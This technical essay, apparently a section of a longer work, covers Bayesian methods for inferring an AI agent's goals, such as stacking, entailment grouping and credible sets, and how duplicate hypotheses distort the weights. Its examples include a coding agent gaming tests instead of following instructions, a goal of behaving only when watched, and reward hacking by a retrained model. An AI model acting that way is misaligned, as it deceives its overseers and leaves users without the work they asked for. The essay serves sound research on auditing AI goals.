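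Suppose a language model reads the coding agent's record and completes the sentence "The agent wants to". It gives twelve wordings of "pass the tests" a probability of 0.05 each, or 0.60 in total. It gives 0.20 to "do what the user asked", which it always words the same way. Adding up the wordings of each goal and rescaling gives the test goal a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. An observer who looks up only one wording of each goal would instead give the test goal a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.20.

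*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by subtracting the probability of each answer's listed wording from the total probability of all its wordings, then adding up the differences. In the example, this is 0.60 − 0.05, or 0.55. According to the paper, competition can't change which answer wins if the probability on strings outside the list is less than the gap in probability between the top two listed answers. The example doesn't meet this condition, since 0.75 of the probability is outside the list and the gap is only 0.15.

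Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a text continues.

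By Bayes' rule, that ratio is proportional to the probability of the question given the answer. For goals, it would be proportional to the likelihood, which is the probability of the record given the goal. The observer could then choose the prior separately, instead of letting it depend on how common a phrase is.

### When to add weights and when to keep one copy

An observer who finds several copies of a goal should add their weights if each copy has only a share of the goal's weight. If each copy already has the goal's full weight, the observer should keep one copy and delete the rest.

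Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, add the weights. Their algorithm infers a goal from an open-ended set by sampling a few candidates at a time. It gives each new candidate an importance weight:

importance weight = prior × likelihood / proposal probability

The proposal probability is the chance that the sampling procedure suggests that goal. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that some goals come to mind more easily than others. After each action the algorithm does the following:

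1. Propose N new goals that fit what the agent has done so far, and calculate their importance weights.
2. Multiply the weights of the older goals by the probability they give to the latest action.
3. Draw N goals from the combined list, with chances proportional to their weights.
4. Combine identical goals by adding their weights.

After the third step, the number of copies of a goal represents its weight. A goal with 80% of the weight fills about 80% of the places, so deleting its extra copies would discard most of its support.

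Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with people in a game called Block Words. Players watch an agent stack lettered blocks and guess which English word it is spelling. If the agent has put "i" on top of "n" and "k", "pink" is an obvious guess. But if it then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the agent would have to take the "t" off again.

The experiment had 100 participants, who each saw 8 of 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses as they watched. The algorithm's guesses overlapped with people's by 0.33 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An exact Bayesian calculation over all 145 to 807 words the blocks could spell scored 0.31. Completing the letters into words scored 0.30 to 0.32, and two random halves of the participants matched each other at 0.44. With 10 samples, the algorithm took about 0.26 seconds per action, compared with 7.3 seconds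 for the exact calculation. On average, the algorithm also gave the true word a slightly higher probability than the exact calculation did.

These results are for the whole algorithm, so they don't show how much the fourth step contributed. Block Words also makes that step easy, because two copies of "pink" have the same letters.

In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) uses a language model to propose descriptions of a hidden rule, such as "powers of two" for the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64. Ellis keeps one copy of each description and weights it by prior times likelihood, because importance weights would require the descriptions' proposal probabilities, which were not available for powerful models such as GPT-4. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior fitted to human judgments, the method closely predicted people's average ratings of which other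 numbers belong. An earlier model of the same task used more than 5,000 hypotheses.

To compare the two corrections, suppose a language model proposes a goal for the coding agent 20 times. It writes "pass the tests" 18 times and "do what the user asked" twice, always in the same words. The two goals have equal priors and fit the record equally well, so each should get a weight of 0.5. Let prior times likelihood be 0.01 for both, and the proposal probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1.

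| Weight of each copy | Treatment of copies | Pass the tests | Do what the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | Add | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prior × likelihood | Keep one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance weight | Add | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance weight | Keep one | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each copy of the test goal has an importance weight of 0.011 and each copy of the user goal has a weight of 0.1, so the 18 copies of the test goal add up to about 0.2, as do the 2 copies of the user goal. An observer who also deletes duplicates after dividing by the proposal probability reverses the original error and favors the user goal, because the test goal is then penalized twice for being easy to think of.

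Importance weights are right on average but vary by chance from sample to sample. If the model writes the test goal 17 times and the user goal 3 times, the weights become 0.39 and 0.61, while Ellis's method still gives each goal 0.50. Neither method can give weight to a goal the model never writes. If the model proposes the user goal with probability 0.1, that goal would be missing from 12% of lists of 20.

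### When the copies are paraphrases

Exact matching fails when the model words the test goal in 18 different ways, because deleting repeats leaves all 18 sentences in the list. If the two copies of the user goal are still identical, one is deleted, and the test goal gets 18/19 of the weight, or about 0.95. This is worse than leaving the list alone, which would give the test goal 18/20, or 0.9.

Proposal probabilities don't solve this by themselves, because a language model assigns probabilities to sentences, not to goals. Suppose each of the 18 wordings of the test goal has a proposal probability of 0.05. If the observer gives every wording the goal's full prior of 0.01, each has an importance weight of 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The 18 weights add up to 3.6, against 0.2 for the user goal, so the test goal again gets 0.95 of the total. To correct this, the observer can divide the prior among the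 18 wordings, or divide each wording's prior by their total proposal probability of 0.9 instead of by 0.05. Either correction gives the two goals equal weight, but the observer has to know which sentences state the same goal.

In Ellis's method, the choice of prior determines whether paraphrases distort the result. One version uses the probability a language model gives to the sentence. Each wording then has only its own share of the concept's prior, so adding the shares is reasonable. Another version calculates a score from the sentence's embedding. Since paraphrases have similar embeddings, nine wordings of a concept together get about nine times the weight of one.

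Near-duplicates can also crowd out a rival when a system uses only its most probable hypotheses. Ma and colleagues pass only the k most likely goals to the part of their system that chooses actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a system that has a language model write Python programs that could explain an agent's behavior, weights them by Bayes' rule, and predicts from the k most likely. If k is 5, five versions of "pass the tests" could fill all five places, even if "do what the user asked" fits almost as well as each of them.

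Programs are easier to compare than sentences because an observer can run two programs and check whether their outputs match, as program synthesizers do. Ellis's method translates each description into Python, so running the translations would show that "even numbers" and "multiples of two" pick out the same numbers from 1 to 100.

### Grouping sentences by mutual entailment

The most common test of whether two ordinary sentences mean the same thing is mutual entailment, which holds if each sentence must be true whenever the other is. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use this test to group a language model's answers by meaning. They then calculate semantic entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty over meanings instead of exact wordings.

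In the procedure that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes, a language model or a smaller classifier labels each pair in both directions as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The procedure merges the pair only if both labels are entailment. An observer could apply this to goals by comparing sentences such as "the agent wants every test to pass". As with merged reward functions, the merged group then gets a single share of the prior.

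Entailment judgments can be wrong, even for short factual answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment model to merge answers to trivia questions, and an audit of 200 merged pairs found that 8% were clearly wrong. The study also compared several methods that use agreement between answers to predict which ones are correct, and all of them did slightly worse with entailment than with exact matching. But trivia answers are often just a name or a date, so paraphrases are less of a problem for them than for goals, where exact matching would probably do much worse.

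*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared automatic groupings with a person's on three measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Groupings by entailment scored between 0.61 and 0.89, and groupings by embedding similarity scored between 0.60 and 0.88. Entailment therefore had no clear advantage over the simpler method.

People don't always agree on the groups either. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which grouped factual claims, two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a claim belonged in a particular group. Their ratings of the quality of whole groups, from 1 to 5, correlated at only 0.44.

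A judge with a low average error rate can also make frequent mistakes on the pairs that matter most. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) finds that when a judge confuses some pairs of meanings more often than others, this changes how quickly estimates of semantic entropy can improve with more samples, even if the researcher knows the error rates. A judge of goals might almost never confuse "pass the tests" with "do what the user asked" but often confuse it with "pass the tests the agent can see". The observer should check the judge on pairs like the second, where a wrong merge could change the prediction.

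The similarity discount and kernel methods both avoid yes-or-no decisions. Kernel methods calculate an effective number of meanings from the whole table of similarities. For two equally weighted sentences with similarity s, the weighted table has eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, and the effective number is e raised to the entropy of these eigenvalues. It is 1 for identical sentences, 2 for unrelated ones and 1.38 when s is 0.8. The similarity discount is stricter and counts the last pair as 1.11 meanings.

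Both calculations depend on how well the similarities reflect meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many pairs of different ideas score above 0.8 on embedding similarity, so an observer who uses embeddings could treat two distinct goals as almost the same goal.

### When the judgments don't fit together

Real equivalence is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A judge's answers need not follow this rule. Consider three hypotheses about the coding agent:

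- A: "every test in the folder passes"
- B: "the tests pass"
- C: "the test command reports success"

A judge could reasonably match B, which is vague, with both A and C but decide that A and C are different, since skipping tests satisfies only C.

The groups then depend on the algorithm. *VISTA* (2026), which groups responses from models that process images and text, puts all responses connected by a chain of matches in one group, so it would merge all three hypotheses. The algorithm in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) compares each new sentence only with the first member of each group. If the sentences arrive in the order A, B, C, it puts A and B together and leaves C separate, but if B arrives first, it puts all three in one group.

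The order can therefore change the weights, because if every group gets an equal share of the prior, splitting the test family into two groups raises its combined share.

Linking by chains is also sensitive to occasional errors, because one false match joins two groups. With 18 wordings of the test goal and 2 of the user goal, there are 36 pairs that should not match. If the judge wrongly matches each pair with a probability of 1%, and the errors are independent, the two goals end up in one group 30% of the time.

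Requiring every pair in a group to match, as Ma suggests for correlated predictors, prevents almost all such merges but breaks up real families. The 18 test wordings form 153 pairs. Even if the judge recognizes each matching pair 90% of the time, it has about a one in ten million chance of recognizing all 153. A compromise is to require a sentence to match most of a group. *What and Whose Knowledge?* instead groups claims by entailment, then breaks up the larger groups with a second algorithm.

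### Small changes that alter the goal

A few extra words can leave a goal unchanged or turn it into a different one. "Pass the tests" and "pass the tests when watched" have almost the same wording and predict the same behavior when someone is watching, but they may predict opposite behavior when nobody is.

Checking entailment in both directions should keep these two hypotheses apart. An agent that always wants the tests to pass also wants them to pass when someone is watching, but the reverse doesn't follow. However, the prompt in *VISTA* tells the judge to ignore differences in the level of detail and consider only the core claims. That makes sense for grouping descriptions of an image, but a judge of goals given the same instruction could treat "when watched" as a detail and merge the two.

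Such a merge is most dangerous when it hides bad behavior. Suppose "do what the user asked" and "do what the user asked only when watched" fit the record equally well and each have a weight of 0.5. The probability that the agent follows instructions on an unwatched task is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. The average prediction is 0.5, but if the observer merges the two and keeps the shorter wording, the prediction rises to 0.9.

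The entries on the list should exclude each other, so keeping both sentences isn't enough if one includes the other. An agent that always wants to pass the tests satisfies both "pass the tests" and "pass the tests when watched". Changing the second to "pass the tests only when watched" makes them exclusive, though the observer still has to say what the agent does when nobody is watching.

Sometimes the extra words describe a narrower version of a goal. "Pass the tests to impress the reviewer" is one way of wanting to pass the tests, so its prior should be taken from the broader goal's prior. If the broader goal has a prior of 0.5 and the observer thinks one in ten agents with that goal would have this motive, the narrower goal gets 0.05 and the remaining versions share 0.45.

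An observer can catch some of these mistakes by asking the judge for a situation in which agents with the two goals would act differently, instead of asking whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

### Measuring the effect in AI systems

No study published so far appears to directly measure how much near-duplicates distort the weights on an AI system's possible goals. Pope and colleagues come closest, because they know which persona they gave the model and report how many groups of prompts led to it. But they don't weight the hypotheses against each other, so their results show only how common duplicates are.

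Pope and colleagues' method of merging hypotheses addresses a weakness of entailment. The hypotheses often combine several differences, such as differences in tone, style and content. Neither "it flatters users and writes long answers" nor "it flatters users and avoids criticism" entails the other, even if flattery is what makes both useful. Pope and colleagues have a language model use each hypothesis to guess which version of the model wrote a response, then group hypotheses whose scores are correlated across a shared set of responses. This can detect overlap that entailment misses, but like any merging based on observed behavior, it can't separate two hypotheses that differ only in situations outside that set.

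AuditBench has most of what a direct measurement needs, since its researchers know every model's hidden behavior. They could pool the predictions from all 16 runs on a model, weight them with and without merging, and compare how much weight the true behavior gets. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of runs, or between 5 and 6 of every 16 on average. Models where only one or two runs succeeded would be the most informative, because the correct prediction might appear just once or twice among 160 predictions, alongside many copies of a wrong one.

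## Averaging methods that duplicates disturb less

Merging duplicates requires judging which goals are the same, and a wrong merge can hide a rival hypothesis. An observer can avoid many of these judgments by keeping the duplicates and changing the averaging or reporting method. Stacking chooses weights by how well the combined prediction performs. Credible sets report groups of hypotheses instead of single ones. A continuous goal space has no list of hypotheses to duplicate, though duplication can return in another form.

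### Stacking

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is true. Stacking instead looks for the weights that give the best combined prediction on held-out data. Most early versions combined only point forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended the method to whole probability distributions. For n observations, they choose the weights that maximize

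(1/n) × [sum over observations i of log(sum over models k of wₖ × pₖ(yᵢ))]

Each weight wₖ is at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The term pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k assigns to observation i after being fitted to all the other observations, so a model can't score well by memorizing the data.

An exact duplicate adds nothing to the set of possible mixtures. Giving weights of 0.2 and 0.3 to two copies of a model has the same effect as giving 0.5 to one copy, so the best mixture stays the same however many copies are on the list.

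Suppose the coding agent has done ten tasks in which the tests contradict the instructions, and it satisfied the tests in five of them. As before, each test variant gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent satisfies the tests on a task, and "do what the user asked" gives 0.1. These hypotheses have no parameters to fit, so their held-out predictions are also 0.9 and 0.1. If the test variants have a total weight of v, the mixture's probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × v. The score is highest when this equals the observed frequency of 0.5, so v is 0.5.

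| | One test variant on the list | Nine test variants on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian weight of the test family (equal priors) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian prediction for the next such task | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Stacking weight of the test family | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stacking prediction for the next such task | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Yao and colleagues showed the same contrast with data simulated from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates were N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1), so none was correct. They added more and more copies of N(4, 1) to the list, using samples of 15 observations and averaging the results over 500 repetitions. As the copies increased, Bayesian averaging put more weight on N(4, 1) and its predictions got worse. The stacking predictions changed only by numerical noise.

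N(3, 1) is the candidate closest to the truth, but samples of 15 often fit its neighbor, N(4, 1), better. With one copy of each model and equal priors, N(4, 1) gets more weight than N(3, 1) in about 35% of samples. With ten copies of N(4, 1), their combined weight exceeds that of N(3, 1) in about 58% of samples. With plenty of data, stacking gives N(3, 1) a weight of about 0.62 and N(4, 1) about 0.38. It makes no difference how the 0.38 is divided among the copies.

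Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, calls this immunity to duplicates a unique feature of stacking. A dilution prior that fixes a family's total weight also withstands exact copies, but unlike stacking, it requires someone to identify the copies first.

Near-duplicates slightly enlarge the set of possible mixtures, so stacking can overfit noise when there are few observations. Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable in extremely small samples, and even without near-duplicates, the weight of 0.5 from ten tasks has a standard error of about 0.2. To predict new tasks, an observer should also hold out whole tasks instead of single actions, because actions within one task tend to resemble each other.

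### What a stacking weight measures

A stacking weight isn't the probability that the agent has a goal. Suppose the agent satisfied the tests in four of the ten tasks instead of five, and the list has one test variant. The Bayes factor is then 81 in favor of "do what the user asked", which gets a posterior of 0.99 but a stacking weight of only 0.625. The stacked probability that the agent satisfies the tests in the next task is 0.40, which matches the record, while the Bayesian probability is 0.11.

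A model's Bayesian weight is the probability that it produced all the data, whereas its stacking weight estimates the probability that it will produce the next data point (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024, *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*). According to Yao, if the models' predictions differ clearly, a model's stacking weight is roughly the share of cases in which it predicts best. In the example, the test variant predicts best in 40% of tasks and gets a weight of 0.375.

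That weight would make sense for an agent that switches between two goals from task to task. If the agent has a single goal, the weights more likely mean that the right hypothesis is missing. Under "do what the user asked", an agent would satisfy the tests in four or more of ten such tasks only about 1% of the time, and the test variant fits even worse. Perhaps the agent follows the tests only when the instructions are vague. Hierarchical stacking, an extension Yao describes, lets the weights vary with the situation, so it could reveal such a pattern if the observer records how vague each instruction was.

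Stacking can predict better than Bayesian averaging when every hypothesis is wrong, because it doesn't assume that the list contains a true one. As data accumulate, Bayesian weights almost always concentrate on a single model, even if a mixture would predict better. Reichelt and colleagues add that a new sample from the same source can change which model gets most of the weight.

Under stacking, the division of weight within a family is arbitrary. If nine test variants make identical predictions, giving all the weight to the first predicts as well as spreading it evenly, so the split depends on the software. An observer should therefore report only the family's total weight.

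The same indifference is dangerous when two rival goals predict the same recorded behavior. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well, so stacking could give either one a weight of zero. If one fits even slightly better on every move, the other is certain to get zero. Suppose "get the coin" gives each of 20 recorded moves a probability of 0.90 and "go right" gives each 0.89. Stacking then puts all the weight on "get the coin". With equal priors, Bayes' rule would give "go right" a weight of 0.44, which much better reflects how weak the evidence against it is. When the coin is moved, the agent still goes right, and an observer who used stacking has no weight on the goal that predicts this.

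Yao and colleagues report a case like this from political science. In their data on United States Senate elections, one variable measures which party's candidate is closer to the voters' own positions, and a strongly correlated one measures which candidate leans more strongly in the voters' direction. Stacking put almost no weight on any model with the closeness variable, so that variable's averaged coefficient was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. Bayesian averaging gave −0.22 with a standard error of 0.95 on one version of the data. The stacked figures may not harm predictions, but a reader who wants to know why people vote as they do could conclude that closeness certainly doesn't matter.

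A prior on the weights would keep them away from zero, and Yao and colleagues suggest strong priors when there are many models. But a uniform prior over all sets of ten weights would inflate the duplicates' share again. Before any data, each entry would have an expected weight of 0.1, so the nine test variants together would have 0.9. To prevent this, the observer would again have to give the family of variants a fixed share.

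### Reporting a group instead of its members

Geneticists have a similar problem when they want to explain a trait, such as cholesterol level, as well as predict it. In fine-mapping, they search for the sites in the genome where a difference in DNA affects the trait. People inherit neighboring sites together, so typical studies contain many pairs of sites with correlations above 0.99, and some with a correlation of exactly 1.

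Picking either site of an identical pair is enough for prediction. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) points out that it isn't enough for learning about the world, where the right conclusion is that one of the two sites matters and the data can't show which. If exactly one site has an effect and it has an identical twin, each of the two gets an inclusion probability of about 0.5, even though the data leave almost no doubt that one of them matters.

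The problem gets worse with two effects. Suppose sites 1 and 2 are identical, sites 3 and 4 are identical, and the data show that each pair contains one site with an effect. All four sites then have an inclusion probability of 0.5. They would also have a probability of 0.5 if the data showed that either sites 1 and 2 both have effects or sites 3 and 4 both do, so a reader can't tell from the individual probabilities which result was found.

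Wang and colleagues therefore report credible sets. A 95% credible set is a group of sites with at least a 95% probability of containing one that has an effect. Their method, SuSiE (short for "sum of single effects"), models the trait as a sum of several effects, each belonging to exactly one site:

1. Choose a maximum number of effects, such as ten.
2. Take one effect, subtract the current estimates of the others from the data, and calculate the probability that each site is responsible for what remains.
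3. Do the same for every other effect, and repeat the cycle until the probabilities settle.
4. For each effect, add sites to its set in order of probability until their total exceeds 0.95.

In the example with two pairs, this gives the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Nobody has to group the sites beforehand, which Wang and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that first cluster the variables and require an arbitrary choice of how many groups to make.

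If the maximum is higher than the real number of effects, the leftover effects spread over many unrelated sites and produce large, useless sets. SuSiE discards any set whose purity, the smallest absolute correlation between any two of its members, is below 0.5. This cutoff is arbitrary, but most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05, so moving the cutoff would change little.

*Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* found that SuSiE sometimes returned overlapping sets, or sets whose sites were strongly correlated with sites already selected. The study tried limits of 2 to 10 on the number of sets and kept the largest limit that produced neither.

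### A credible set of goals

An observer of the coding agent could report goals in the same way. In the earlier example where the record favored the variants, the half-and-half prior left the rival with 0.25 and each variant with 0.083. A 95% set must then include all ten hypotheses, which correctly shows that the record hasn't ruled out "do what the user asked".

Now the agent does another task in which the tests contradict the instructions, and it satisfies the tests. The Bayes factor of 9 raises the family weight to 0.964 and lowers the rival's to 0.036. Each of the nine variants has a weight of 0.107, and together they form a 95% set. The observer can report a 96% probability that the agent wants the tests to pass in one of nine senses, but has no evidence about which one.

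Credible sets fix weight splitting in the report but not duplicate inflation. The simplest version of SuSiE gives every site the same prior, so nine identical sites start with nine times the weight of a lone one. That can be right in genetics, where each site may have its own chance of affecting the trait. With goals, it would let weak evidence produce a confident report. A set of the nine variants needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95%. Under equal priors, it starts at 9 to 1 and needs a Bayes factor of only about 2.1, compared with 19 under the half-and-half prior. SuSiE also allows unequal priors, so an observer could give each family a fixed share of the prior and still report credible sets.

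The purity rule also needs changes. For goals, purity could be the lowest correlation between the predictions of any two members over a fixed set of tasks, including some outside the agent's record. A geneticist can usually ignore an impure set, but an observer shouldn't, because if it contains both "do what the user asked" and "pass the tests", those are the two goals the next experiment should separate.

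Some studies then pick one member to represent each set. *Variant selection to maximize variance explained in cis-Mendelian randomization* selects the site with the highest inclusion probability. Picking one member is convenient for later calculations, but when the members are goals, it has the same risk as merging them.

### A continuous space of goals

Instead of listing goals, an observer can describe each one by a few numbers. For example, an agent's reward might be

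reward = a × (share of tests passed) + b × (share of instructions followed)

Each pair of values for a and b is one possible goal. The observer gives the pairs a prior and updates it on the agent's behavior to get a posterior over the plane. Describing one region of the plane in nine ways doesn't change its probability, just as with regions of a network's parameters. Yao likewise recommends using a continuous space that includes all the separate models rather than combining a long list of weak ones.

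In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues did this for language models. They first trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. They then tried to recover it from the model's outputs:

1. The trained model and the original model each continue the same prompt in about 20 tokens, or word pieces.
2. A fixed encoder turns each continuation into a list of numbers, its features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features.
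3. Every weight starts with an independent normal prior centered on 0.
4. The method treats the trained model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair. The probability of that preference is 1 / [1 + exp(−α × difference in reward)], where α is a fixed constant.
5. The data arrive in five rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

The inferred reward ranked the trained model's continuation higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a second experiment, on helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models. Bou and colleagues also retrained the original model with the average inferred reward. Rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first-round reward led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And".

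The researchers also used the spread of the posterior to find outputs affected by irrelevant keywords they had inserted as markers. Scoring outputs by uncertainty about the reward gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. AUC is the chance that a marked output scores higher than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average reward alone gave 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier was close to guessing.

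These results show that a posterior over rewards is practical for small and medium-sized language models. But the weights apply to an encoder's features, which have no simple names, so an observer can't read a goal such as "avoid insults" from them. The reward must also be a weighted sum of those features, which Bou and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive for complex behavior.

### Duplicates return as correlated features

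A continuous space removes duplicate goals but not duplicate features. Suppose the reward includes "share of tests passed", "number of tests passed" and "absence of failing tests", scaled to be identical. The agent's behavior depends only on the sum of their weights. If each weight has an independent prior with variance 1, the sum of j weights has variance j. Barbieri and colleagues note that under such priors the marginal likelihood depends strongly on the number of copies, even though the models are the same. The g-prior avoids this for copied predictors because it accounts for their correlations.

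The table shows the effect on the coding agent when the reward contains j copies of the test feature and one feature for following instructions. The second row assumes the agent values both. The last two rows assume the total effect of the test features, estimated from the data alone, is 2 with the given standard error.

| | 1 copy | 4 copies | 9 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior variance of the total test effect | 1 | 4 | 9 |
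| Prior probability that tests matter more than instructions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Posterior mean, standard error of 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Posterior mean, standard error of 0.1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Extra copies make the observer expect the tests to matter more, and the prior then shrinks estimates less strongly toward zero. Unlike the inflation from exact duplicates on a list, this distortion fades as the data measure the effect more precisely. It persists for any effect that can't be estimated from the record, such as the value of a key when the agent has always needed it to open a door.

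Correlated features also make the posterior look more certain than it is. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by treating the weights as independent, and they measure the remaining ambiguity by the posterior's log volume. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log volume fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, while the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at about 75%. They take the fall as evidence that the data had narrowed down the possible rewards.

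But if two identical features have weights whose priors have variance 1, data can't determine how the total effect is divided between them, so each weight's true posterior variance never falls below 0.5. The independent approximation makes both variances shrink toward zero, and the measured volume shrinks with them. Part of the reported fall could therefore come from the approximation.

If the observer knows which features are copies, giving each of the j copies a prior variance of 1/j returns the variance of their sum to 1. If features are correlated but not copies, the observer can first replace them with uncorrelated combinations. Bou and colleagues standardize their features, which equalizes their spread but doesn't remove the correlations. Measuring the correlations takes only a sample of outputs, so it is easier than judging whether two sentences describe the same goal.
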